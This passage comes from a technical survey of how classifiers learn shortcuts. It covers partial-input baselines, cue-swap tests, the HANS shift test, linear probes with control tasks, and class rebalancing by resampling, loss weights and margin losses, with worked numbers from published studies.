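score(*w*, *l*) = ln count(*w*, *l*) × ln( P(*l* | *w*) / P(*l*) )

The first factor favours phrases that often occur with the label, and the second favours phrases that make the label more likely. Without the first logarithm, the top phrase for contradictions was "in the", which is common but barely predictive.

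A low partial-input score is harder to interpret. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the majority-class baseline on six. On the four smallest datasets, which had roughly 10,000 examples or fewer, it predicted the majority class every time. The model may have collapsed for lack of data even if the hypotheses contained usable cues. A partial-input model therefore needs the same checks for failed training as any other model.

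Even a well-trained partial-input model can miss a shortcut that spans both parts of the input. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A model given both sentences could then get every answer right. They also looked for a similar effect in the real SNLI dataset, where a hypothesis-only BERT model was 70.1% accurate. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, resolving 15% of the cases that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

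Hiding part of a medical image can reveal a shortcut, but it can also miss one. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out a box around the lungs in chest X-rays and trained a network on the rest. The network still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view. On eye photographs, hiding the optic disc brought the AUROC for glaucoma close to chance, but a model that saw only the disc was sensitive to the size of the visible area. When the researchers enlarged that area for just one of the two classes, the AUROC rose to 1.0, although disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma.

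### Depression interviews

DAIC-WOZ is a set of 189 mental health interviews conducted by Ellie, an animated interviewer. A person in another room controls Ellie, choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Burdisso and colleagues had 107 interviews for training, 30 of them with depressed participants, and 35 for evaluation, 12 with depressed participants. Always answering "not depressed" would give a macro-F1 of 0.40 on the evaluation set.

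A Longformer, a relative of BERT that accepts long texts, reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 when fine-tuned on only the participants' side of the conversation and 0.84 when fine-tuned on only Ellie's questions.

To find out why, they used a second model, a graph network that assigns each word a probability of belonging to the depressed class. The most predictive words in Ellie's questions clustered in the second half of the interviews, where Ellie asks about past mental-health problems. Participants who report a diagnosis of depression get follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now", so the follow-ups reveal the participant's answer. A Longformer trained on Ellie's questions from the second half again scored 0.84, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60. This shortcut would be of little use for finding people with undiagnosed depression.

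Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* and added test-set scores and two more collections. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls. The table shows macro-F1, and the development set is the one Burdisso and colleagues used for evaluation.

| Data | Model | Questions only | Participant's words only |
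|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ development set, 2024 study | Longformer | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set, 2026 study | Longformer | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set, both studies | Graph network | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set | Longformer | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set | Graph network | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| E-DAIC test set | Longformer | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | Longformer | 0.98 | 0.79 |
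| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | Graph network | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The differences between the DAIC-WOZ scores depend on very few interviews. The per-class F1 scores from 2024 imply 5 errors in 35 interviews with the questions and 9 with the participants' words. Those from 2026 imply 8 and 9. Even the larger difference, four interviews, gives a p-value of at least 0.125 on McNemar's test. The reversal on the test set also seems to depend on four interviews. The published scores fit a Longformer that found 7 of 14 depressed participants from their own words and 3 of 14 from the questions, with 5 false alarms each time.

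Tuning probably inflated the development scores as well. Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 settings per model and had no labels for a separate test set. In the later study, which also picked its configurations by development score, both graph networks scored 0.26 lower on the test set than on the development set.

It is therefore uncertain how much Ellie's questions reveal in new interviews, although her follow-up questions are a plausible cue. Watawana and colleagues suggest that the Longformer's test result may mean context-sensitive models partly avoid relying on the shortcut. A questions-only model cannot show this because its input has no participant responses that it could use instead of the questions.

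The ANDROIDS result is much stronger. A score of 0.98 on 116 people corresponds to about two errors, too few to attribute to chance. It also shows that a shortcut does not require skewed labels. The source of the cue is less clear. The graph network picked out questions about family, the past week and work, but the transcripts may also contain traces of the participant. Watawana and colleagues ran speech recognition on all the audio outside the participant's turns. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's text includes "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that speech recognition software sometimes produces from silence. If depressed participants pause for longer, a questions-only model could be detecting those pauses.

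Neither study tested whether a model that receives the whole interview relies on the questions. Researchers could test this by deleting the follow-up questions from the test interviews and checking whether the predictions change.

### Removing or swapping the cue

Before editing anything, a developer can score the existing test cases where the cue and the label disagree. In the first section's worked example, these are the two positives without the cue and the three negatives with it, and the cue model gets all five wrong. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but editing the cue makes every test case informative.

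| Test data for the cue model | Positives found (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Accuracy | F1 on positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 3 | 95% | 0.76 |
| Cue removed from every case | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Cue removed where present and added where absent | 2 | 87 | 5% | 0.04 |

When the cue is removed, the model predicts "negative" every time. Its accuracy falls by only five points, so the damage is easy to miss without the per-class F1. Swapping the cue has a much larger effect because the cue is now associated with the wrong class. A model that had learned the target signal would keep its original scores in both tests.

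Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of swap with the cues they had planted. In the emotion-labelled dataset, "honestly" appeared in all the excited training comments and none of the neutral ones. BERT was 91% accurate on test comments with the same pattern and 20% accurate when they reversed the pattern, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.35. Planting a cue is also a good way to check that a shortcut test can detect one.

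### Minimally edited pairs

When a cue is hard to remove without making the text unnatural, an annotator can keep the cue and edit the rest of the input just enough to change the correct label. A model that relies on the cue will still predict the original label.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used such edits to test whether a strong partial-input score means that the full model relies on the same shortcut. They chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, then rewrote the premise. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows once the premise is moved to the Sahara. They edited 300 SNLI examples and 300 from a related task.

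A hypothesis-only model was 70% accurate on the original SNLI test set, but a model that used only the hypothesis would have failed on most of the edited examples. A RoBERTa model trained on the ordinary data got about 73% of the edited examples right, so it had learned to use the premise despite the shortcut. The word-counting model, which also saw both sentences, scored 16%. RoBERTa did not always use the premise, since its accuracy was only 42% when the edit changed the answer from "neutral" to "entailment".

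Writing the pairs by hand takes time, and Srikanth and Rudinger also had a second person check each label. Román Jaimes instead had one language model write the edits and kept only those that every model on a panel of judges accepted. Román Jaimes mainly measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the model classifies both versions correctly. Before any repair, the model with 89.4% accuracy had a consistency of 63.5% on 468 pairs. If its errors had been independent and equally common on both versions, consistency would have been about 80%.

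### HANS, a test set built to break a shortcut

A shift test is a held-out test set in which the suspected shortcut is no longer correlated with the label. The classic example is HANS, the set of sentence pairs from the previous section. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) designed it around three rules that work for most MNLI pairs.

| Rule a model might use | Example where the rule fails |
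|---|---|
| A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| A sentence implies any unbroken stretch of itself | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| A sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

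For each rule, HANS has five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. BERT and three older models were almost always right when the rule was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. The models were answering "entailment" nearly every time, so a single average over HANS would have been close to 50% and looked like guessing. For this reason, a shift test needs separate scores for each class, as any skewed test does.

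Testing on shifted data also requires several training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the new classification head and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Depending on the run, someone who tested only one could conclude that BERT had learned the shortcut completely or had largely avoided it.

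### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

Data from another site can expose an unidentified shortcut, provided the shortcut does not hold there. In the X-ray study mentioned in the first section, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did.

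| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New images from both training hospitals | 0.931 |
| Same images, ranked only by each hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.861 |
| New images from Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| New images from the NIH only | 0.733 |
| Images from Indiana | 0.815 |

The network ranked Indiana's X-rays about as well as Mount Sinai's and better than the NIH's, even though its score fell from 0.931 on the combined training hospitals to 0.815 on Indiana's images. The higher score was misleading because much of it came from telling the two training hospitals apart, which a separate network could do for more than 99.9% of their images. Scoring each source separately would have revealed the problem without any external data. The Indiana score is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia.

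### Telling a shortcut from harder data

A model can score lower on shifted data simply because the new cases are harder. Zech and colleagues controlled for this by changing the training data while keeping the same external test set of images from Indiana. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 5% of each set overall. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on Indiana images as on internal ones. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, scores rose on internal images but not on Indiana's.

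A control that takes less work is to compare cases within the shifted data where the cue points to the right answer with cases where it points to the wrong one. HANS allows this comparison because both kinds of sentence pair use the same simple vocabulary. McCoy and colleagues also checked that the second kind was not harder for people. Crowd workers were right on 75% of the pairs where the rules work and 77% of those where they fail, and three linguists averaged 97% overall. The participants found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors did not follow the rules as the models' errors did.

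Training on similar cases can show whether the model is capable of the new task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. The models might have memorised the templates, and results on withheld templates were mixed. For edited text, a useful control is to make equally large edits that leave the cue in place. If these lower the score just as much, the editing itself probably caused the drop.

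Leakage and changed class proportions can also lower performance on new data. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) reports internal AUROCs of at least 0.95 but only 64.7% accuracy on 68 clinical cases. Images of the same patient appeared in both training and test sets, which explains part of the drop. In a separate experiment that kept each patient's images in the same split, macro-F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Healthy cases also made up 21% of the internal test set but 51% of the clinical cases. Developers should therefore split the data by patient and compare per-class recall before attributing a drop to a shortcut.

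### Automated discovery

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue, or at least a particular part of the input. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
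2. The system repairs faulty code and merges near-duplicates. It then keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, after correcting for the number of patterns tested.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. For each pattern that passes, a language model makes small edits that remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks them. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the probability of the associated label.
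4. The confirmed patterns define groups of examples for retraining the classifier.

On MNLI, the search narrowed 625 candidates to 10 patterns. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result for all three seeds. The patterns included known shortcuts. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by up to 15 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 8 points.

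The pattern most strongly associated with a label was a word like "always" in the premise paired with one like "never" in the hypothesis, but the edits did not confirm it as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but the average drop for this pattern was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

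The method was checked for false alarms on two film-review datasets, where the strongest patterns were words such as "excellent" and "worst", which are part of the target signal. Edits that changed the words but kept the sentiment shifted predictions by less than a point on average, and the system confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test.

The results for toxic comments are harder to judge. The system confirmed all ten of its patterns, including mentions of race and religion, which are plausible shortcuts. The largest effect, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Insults often make a comment toxic, so some of the edited comments may have become less toxic. A person still has to decide whether a confirmed pattern is a shortcut or part of the task.

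Retraining with the discovered groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%, and RoBERTa's from 74% to 79%. For toxic comments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59% to 72%, close to the 70% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

UNMASK cannot find shortcuts, such as topic or writing style, that are hard to express as a simple rule. Its edits can also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur together, it usually removes them all at once, so it can overstate the effect of each.

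It also needs enough data for its statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava searched 5,000 examples with balanced labels. Splitting the worked example's 100 cases in half would leave only five positives in each half. After correcting for 172 patterns, the number that reached this stage on MNLI, even that example's very strong cue would be close to the significance threshold. With a few hundred imbalanced labels, a language model's list of candidate patterns may still be useful, but a developer would have to test the plausible ones individually.

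## Probing what the model has represented

A shift test can show that a model fails when a cue disappears, but not whether the model learned the target signal. A collapsed model may carry the signal in its activations without using it, or may not carry it at all, and the right repair depends on which is true. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's frozen activations, helps tell these cases apart.

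### Training a linear probe

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, by training linear classifiers on the activations of two image networks. For a fine-tuned text classifier, the steps are:

1. Freeze the model so that none of its weights change.
2. Run labelled examples through it and save one activation vector per example from a chosen layer. In a BERT-style model this is usually the vector at the start position, and in a model that writes its label it is the vector at the last token before the label.
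3. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector.
4. Score it on held-out examples with AUROC or per-class F1.

For an activation vector *h*, the probe gives the positive class a probability of

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

and fitting chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty, *λ*‖*w*‖². The penalty matters because the vectors are long. With 300 examples and 4,096 activations each, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so its training accuracy means nothing. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical recipe, with one penalised probe per layer and 20% of the data held out. When positives are scarce, stratified cross-validation wastes less data.

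The probe needs examples that the model did not see during fine-tuning. If the model has memorised its training labels, its activations for the training examples can reveal the labels even when its activations for new examples do not.

Probing every layer and keeping the best result inflates the score. With 30 positives and 270 negatives, the best of 32 probes with no predictive power would typically reach an AUROC a little over 0.61 if their errors were independent.

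The choice of vector can also hide a signal. Many image networks average their activations over the whole image before the output layer, which mixes the object with its background. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) got better results by learning which positions to emphasise than by refitting the output layer on the average. Averaging over all the tokens in a long transcript could similarly weaken a signal found in only a few words.

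### What the patterns mean

A model's own score is a linear readout of its final activations. If that score has a good AUROC, changing the threshold may be enough, without a probe. Otherwise, it helps to probe for both the target signal and the suspected shortcut, in the model before and after tuning, using the same examples for all four probes.

| Target signal before tuning | Target signal after tuning | Likely explanation for a collapsed model |
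|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | The output layer is at fault |
| Readable | Not readable | Tuning damaged the representation |
| Not readable | Readable | Tuning built the representation, but the output layer does not use it |
| Not readable | Not readable | The model never represented the signal in a form the probe could read, so more balancing will not help |

These explanations hold for probes on the final activations. If a probe can read the signal in a middle layer but not in the last one, the layers in between have lost it. The bottom row is the least certain, because a probe can fail even when the signal is there, if the signal isn't in linear form or the probe has too few examples.

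A probe is a diagnosis and repairs nothing by itself. The model makes the same predictions afterwards as before.

When classes are imbalanced, the fault is often in the output layer. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained image networks on datasets such as one with 1,000 classes and between 5 and 1,280 pictures per class. They then froze the networks and fitted new classifiers to the activations. Training without balancing the data gave the best activations, and changing only the classifier was enough for strong results on the skewed data. One of their classifiers suits very small datasets. It averages the activations of each class and assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average.

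They also found that the output weights were larger for common classes. Comparing weight sizes doesn't help in checking a two-class softmax head, because its two rows of weights get equal and opposite updates.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) gives an example of lost information. The researchers converted a language model so that its weights took only three values, and it then did badly on multiple-choice exam questions. A probe on its final activations was correct on 26.2% of 14,042 test questions, compared with 43.8% for the original model and 25% for guessing. A better output layer could therefore have recovered very little. The researchers first tested the probe on artificial activations, an easy check worth copying, and it scored 100% when they planted the answer and about chance when they did not.

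Fine-tuning may take much longer to erase information than to change a model's answers. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output. Yet for orders of magnitude more steps, their activations still represented an omitted rule as equivalent to the rules it could replace, and the models could still interpret it in context. A model pre-trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

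The number of steps before the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number before the representation decayed was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the rate therefore doubles the steps before the output changes and quadruples the steps before the representation decays. If this carries over to classifiers, a short run at a modest learning rate is more likely to have suppressed the target signal in the output than to have erased it from the representation. Failed runs may be an exception, since the top layers of Mosbach and colleagues' failed BERT models lost their ability to predict hidden words.

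### How much survives training on data with a shortcut

Models that rely on a shortcut often represent the target signal as well. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary classifiers on datasets with known shortcuts, then replaced the output layer with a logistic regression fitted to the frozen activations. They fitted it on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group (each combination of class and shortcut value), so the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

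| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Original output layer | Refitted on balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or land bird | Background | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of an identity group | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| MNLI: relation between two sentences | Negation in the second sentence | 67.5% | 72.6% |

On CelebA, the original classifier misclassified most of the worst-performing group, although its activations contained enough information for a refitted output layer to classify about nine in ten correctly. The gains on text were smaller. On MNLI, the refitted layer still made most of the original errors, so the output layer explains only a small part of that model's weakness.

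Izmailov and colleagues applied the same test to networks trained to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. These networks did much better than ordinary ones with their original output layers, but the two were about level after refitting. The training had mainly improved how the network weighted its features.

A model may score high after tuning because of what it had already learned, so measuring what tuning added requires probing the untuned model. An image network that had never trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2% when only its output layer was fitted, and training the network on the dataset raised this to 92.9%. Training added more on CelebA and the other image datasets.

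Probes for the shortcut gave less consistent results. On CelebA, gender became harder to detect during training in many of the models, and two other datasets showed no consistent trend. But in Jung and van der Plas's experiments with skewed labels, the language of a text became much easier to detect. A shortcut that becomes easier to detect is therefore a warning sign, but a developer cannot rule out reliance on a shortcut because it became harder to detect or didn't change.

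The method also needs examples that contradict the shortcut. Even the smallest Waterbirds group had 133 validation images, more than many small datasets have in their entire rare class. In a chest X-ray dataset for detecting collapsed lungs, many patients with the condition already had a chest drain as treatment. No healthy patient had one, so no choice of examples could break the link between drain and diagnosis. Refitting raised the worst-group AUROC only from 0.688 to 0.716.

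### When the labels are noisier than the shortcut

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, showed that the target signal survives well only if it predicts the training labels with less noise than the shortcut does. They analysed a two-layer linear network with squared error. If *η*_t² is the variance of the noise in the link between target signal and label, and *η*_s² is the same for the shortcut, the best solution on the training data gives the target signal a share of

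*α* = *η*_s² / (*η*_t² + *η*_s²)

*α* is 0.8 when the target signal's noise has half the standard deviation of the shortcut's, and 0.2 when it has twice. A new output layer can scale a weak target signal back up, but if the network has mixed the two features, this also scales up the shortcut, which is now only noise.

To test the theory, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels and compared probes on the network before and after training. The shortcut in Waterbirds does not match the label in 5% of training images.

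| Flipped labels | Change in worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Change in worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 points | +2.5 points |
| 10% | −5.5 points | +0.5 points |

On Waterbirds, training was already harmful with 6% of labels flipped, just past the point where the target signal became noisier than the spurious one. The probes' labels were noisy too, but equally so before and after training. Izmailov and colleagues' results come from benchmarks with a fairly clean target signal. They may therefore be too optimistic for tasks such as judging suicide risk or the severity of a threat, where experts often disagree about the right label but a shortcut, such as a clinic's stock phrase, is unambiguous.

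### A probe can learn the task itself

A flexible probe trained on enough data may learn the task itself from simpler information in the activations, such as the identity of each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one everywhere the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

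| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what the model has represented. Smaller hidden layers, weight decay and fewer training examples could all raise selectivity, but dropout and early stopping did not reliably do so.

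A classifier of whole texts has no recurring word to which a control could assign a fixed random label, but its data may have recurring clinics or speakers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that adapts well to this case. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning work when transplanted, which depends partly on a state's position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. To test for a clinic shortcut, one could similarly shuffle the labels within each clinic. If the real probe barely beats this control, it is mostly relying on information about the clinic.

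Low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had been highly selective in other tests still scored 74.5% on the random parts of speech. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. These labels are easier to learn from a model that represents word identity clearly.

Description length, which Lovering and colleagues used to measure extractability, is an alternative to control tasks. One version trains the probe on the first few examples, charges it −log₂ *p* bits for the next label, adds that example to the training data and continues:

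*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ, earlier examples)

Encoding 300 labels with 10% positives takes about 141 bits using the class frequencies alone. A probe that needs only 80 bits has found something in the representation that it can use after seeing few labels. A probe that has to memorise saves few bits, because its code length depends on how well it predicts each label before seeing it. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this kind of measure avoids the tuning of probe settings that selectivity requires.

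### Readable information may go unused

*What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. In the CelebA result, for example, hair colour was readable from the representation, but the original output layer made poor use of it. Similarly, finding a readable shortcut does not show that the model relies on it.

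Testing for use requires an intervention. If *u* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, replacing each activation vector with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

removes whatever lies along the probe's direction. An output layer with weights *v* then changes its score by exactly (*h*·*u*)(*v*·*u*). If *v*·*u* is zero, the output layer ignores that direction, however well the probe can read it. For an earlier layer, one has to run the rest of the network on *h*′ and compare the predictions. Removing a random direction as well shows how much any such edit disturbs the model.

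If predictions stay the same after a direction is removed, the model may still use the cue, because the same information may also lie along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction does not test necessity. As its title suggests, one should train a new probe on the edited activations, and if that probe can still detect the cue, the removal was incomplete. When a cue is easy to edit in the input, the swap test from the previous section is a simpler way to check whether the model uses it.

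### Probes that adopt the shortcut

A probe trained on the same small, skewed labels as the model can learn the same shortcut. The clearest evidence comes from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), in which Hill, LaBonte and colleagues also fitted new output layers to frozen activations. They varied the ratio of minority-group to majority-group examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data. The new layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data was more balanced than the training data. When the two were equally skewed, it did no better than ordinary training.

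A probe fitted on skewed data can therefore score poorly on the worst group even when the model represents the target signal, and score well on average even when it doesn't. In the first section's worked example, only two positives lack the cue, so balancing the four groups would leave eight cases. Editing the texts so that each appears once with the cue and once without it gives the probe 200 examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Both versions of a text must stay in the same fold.

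Testing a probe on a new source can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on seven language models to grade 6,049 essays by language learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages. Intermediate levels were heavily over-represented. They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

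| Grader | New essays from the same collections | Essays from a collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text length, sentence length and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' lead over three crude measurements shrank from 0.141 to 0.043 on unseen collections. The collection was a strong cue to an essay's level, since only 2 of 806 essays in one Italian set were at the upper-intermediate level or above, compared with 76% in one English set. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the collections used different rating methods and the crude measurements also did worse.

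*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes probes that perform well on familiar data but appear to learn spurious correlations, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites cases where probes for true statements fail on negated ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes also lost much of their advantage over a classifier that used only the prompts' words when tested on an independent set of prompts. A word-based classifier is a useful baseline for any probe on text.

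A probe can fail on new data because the information is gone or because its relation to the activations has changed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, but probes trained and tested within each task could still do well, so the information was still there and its relation to the activations had changed. Fitting a second probe on some of the new data separates the two explanations, provided those data do not contain a shortcut of their own.

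## Rebalancing the data or the loss

When a model neglects the rare class and changing the decision threshold does not help, developers usually try to make the classes count equally in training. They can change which examples the model sees, how much each example's loss counts, or the loss function. All three can speed up learning of the rare class, but the benefit often fades in long training runs.

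### Subsetting, upsampling and upweighting

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compare three ways to balance classes:

- **Subsetting** discards random examples from the larger classes until every class is as small as the smallest. This happens once, before training.
- **Upsampling** keeps all the data but changes how the code fills each batch. For each place in the batch, it picks a class with equal probability, then picks a random example from that class.
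- **Upweighting** leaves the data and batches alone and multiplies the loss of each rare-class example by the imbalance ratio.

The table shows what a model would see in one epoch on a dataset of 10 positives and 90 negatives.

| Method | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 10, once each | 90, once each |
| Subsetting | 10, once each | The same 10 every epoch, once each |
| Upsampling, 100 draws | 10, about 5 times each | About 39 different ones, some more than once |
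| Upweighting | 10, once each, with 9 times the loss | 90, once each |

Upsampling and upweighting push the model in the same direction on average, but upweighted updates vary more from batch to batch. With upweighting, some small batches contain no positives, and in the rest each positive counts nine times. Upsampled batches almost always contain both classes.

A short run with upsampling also resembles subsetting, as Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, point out. After *k* random draws from *N* common examples, the expected number of different ones seen is

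*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*)

On average, the model has seen about 39 of the 90 negatives after one epoch, 73 after three and nearly all of them after ten. By then it has seen each positive about 50 times, so it has had many chances to memorise the positives.

### Adjusting logits and margins

Other methods change the loss formula. If *z*ₖ is the model's score for class *k* before the softmax, known as a logit, and *y* is the correct class, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is

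ln Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ − *z*_y)

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analyse several alternatives. Logit adjustment comes in two versions. The simpler one trains the model as usual and then predicts the class with the highest value of

*z*ₖ − *τ* ln *N*ₖ

where *N*ₖ is the number of training examples in class *k* and *τ* is a setting to tune. With two classes, this only moves the threshold. For 90 negatives and 10 positives, *τ* = 1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1.

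The other version puts the adjustment into the training loss:

ln Σₖ e^((*z*ₖ + *τ* ln *N*ₖ) − (*z*_y + *τ* ln *N*_y))

This adds an offset that favors common classes to the logits during training, so the model must raise a rare class's own logit further to classify that class's examples correctly. The developer removes the offset at prediction time.

A margin loss requires a wider gap between the correct logit and the others when the correct class is rare:

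ln Σₖ e^((*z*ₖ − *z*_y)/*δ*_y), with *δ*ₖ = *N*ₖ^(−*γ*)

At *γ* = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. With 90 negatives, 10 positives and *γ* = 0.5, the loss requires a gap three times as wide for positives as for negatives, which moves the decision boundary away from the positives.

A similar method, class-dependent temperature, divides each logit by its own class's *δ* before comparing them. Mor and Carmon found that in linear models with two classes, the choice of *δ* does not affect the final solution, and that with three or more, the model may fail to fit training data that a linear model could separate perfectly.

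### Why weights help early and then fade

Without class weights, a model learns to tell common classes apart long before it can tell rare ones apart. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyzed their simplified network with each class weighted in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. With these weights, common classes separate from each other at the same time as rare classes do. Separating common classes from rare ones takes longest, but at most 1.41 times as long as the other separations.

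| Imbalance ratio | Slowest distinction relative to fastest, no weights | With square-root weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.29 |

Under the same equations, weights inversely proportional to class size itself would overshoot, and the model would separate the rare classes first. But when Zhao and Thrampoulidis used such weights in their experiment on handwritten digits, the model learned the classes at fairly similar rates. The theory therefore doesn't settle which weights are best, but it is a reason to try the milder ones.

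In this theory, the loss weights change how fast the model learns but not the solution it eventually reaches. A model with enough parameters eventually fits every label, so avoiding errors on one class no longer requires making errors on another.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 cat photographs from 5,000 dog photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions at first, but after 1,000 epochs the share of test images the networks labelled "dog" no longer had a clear relationship to the weights.

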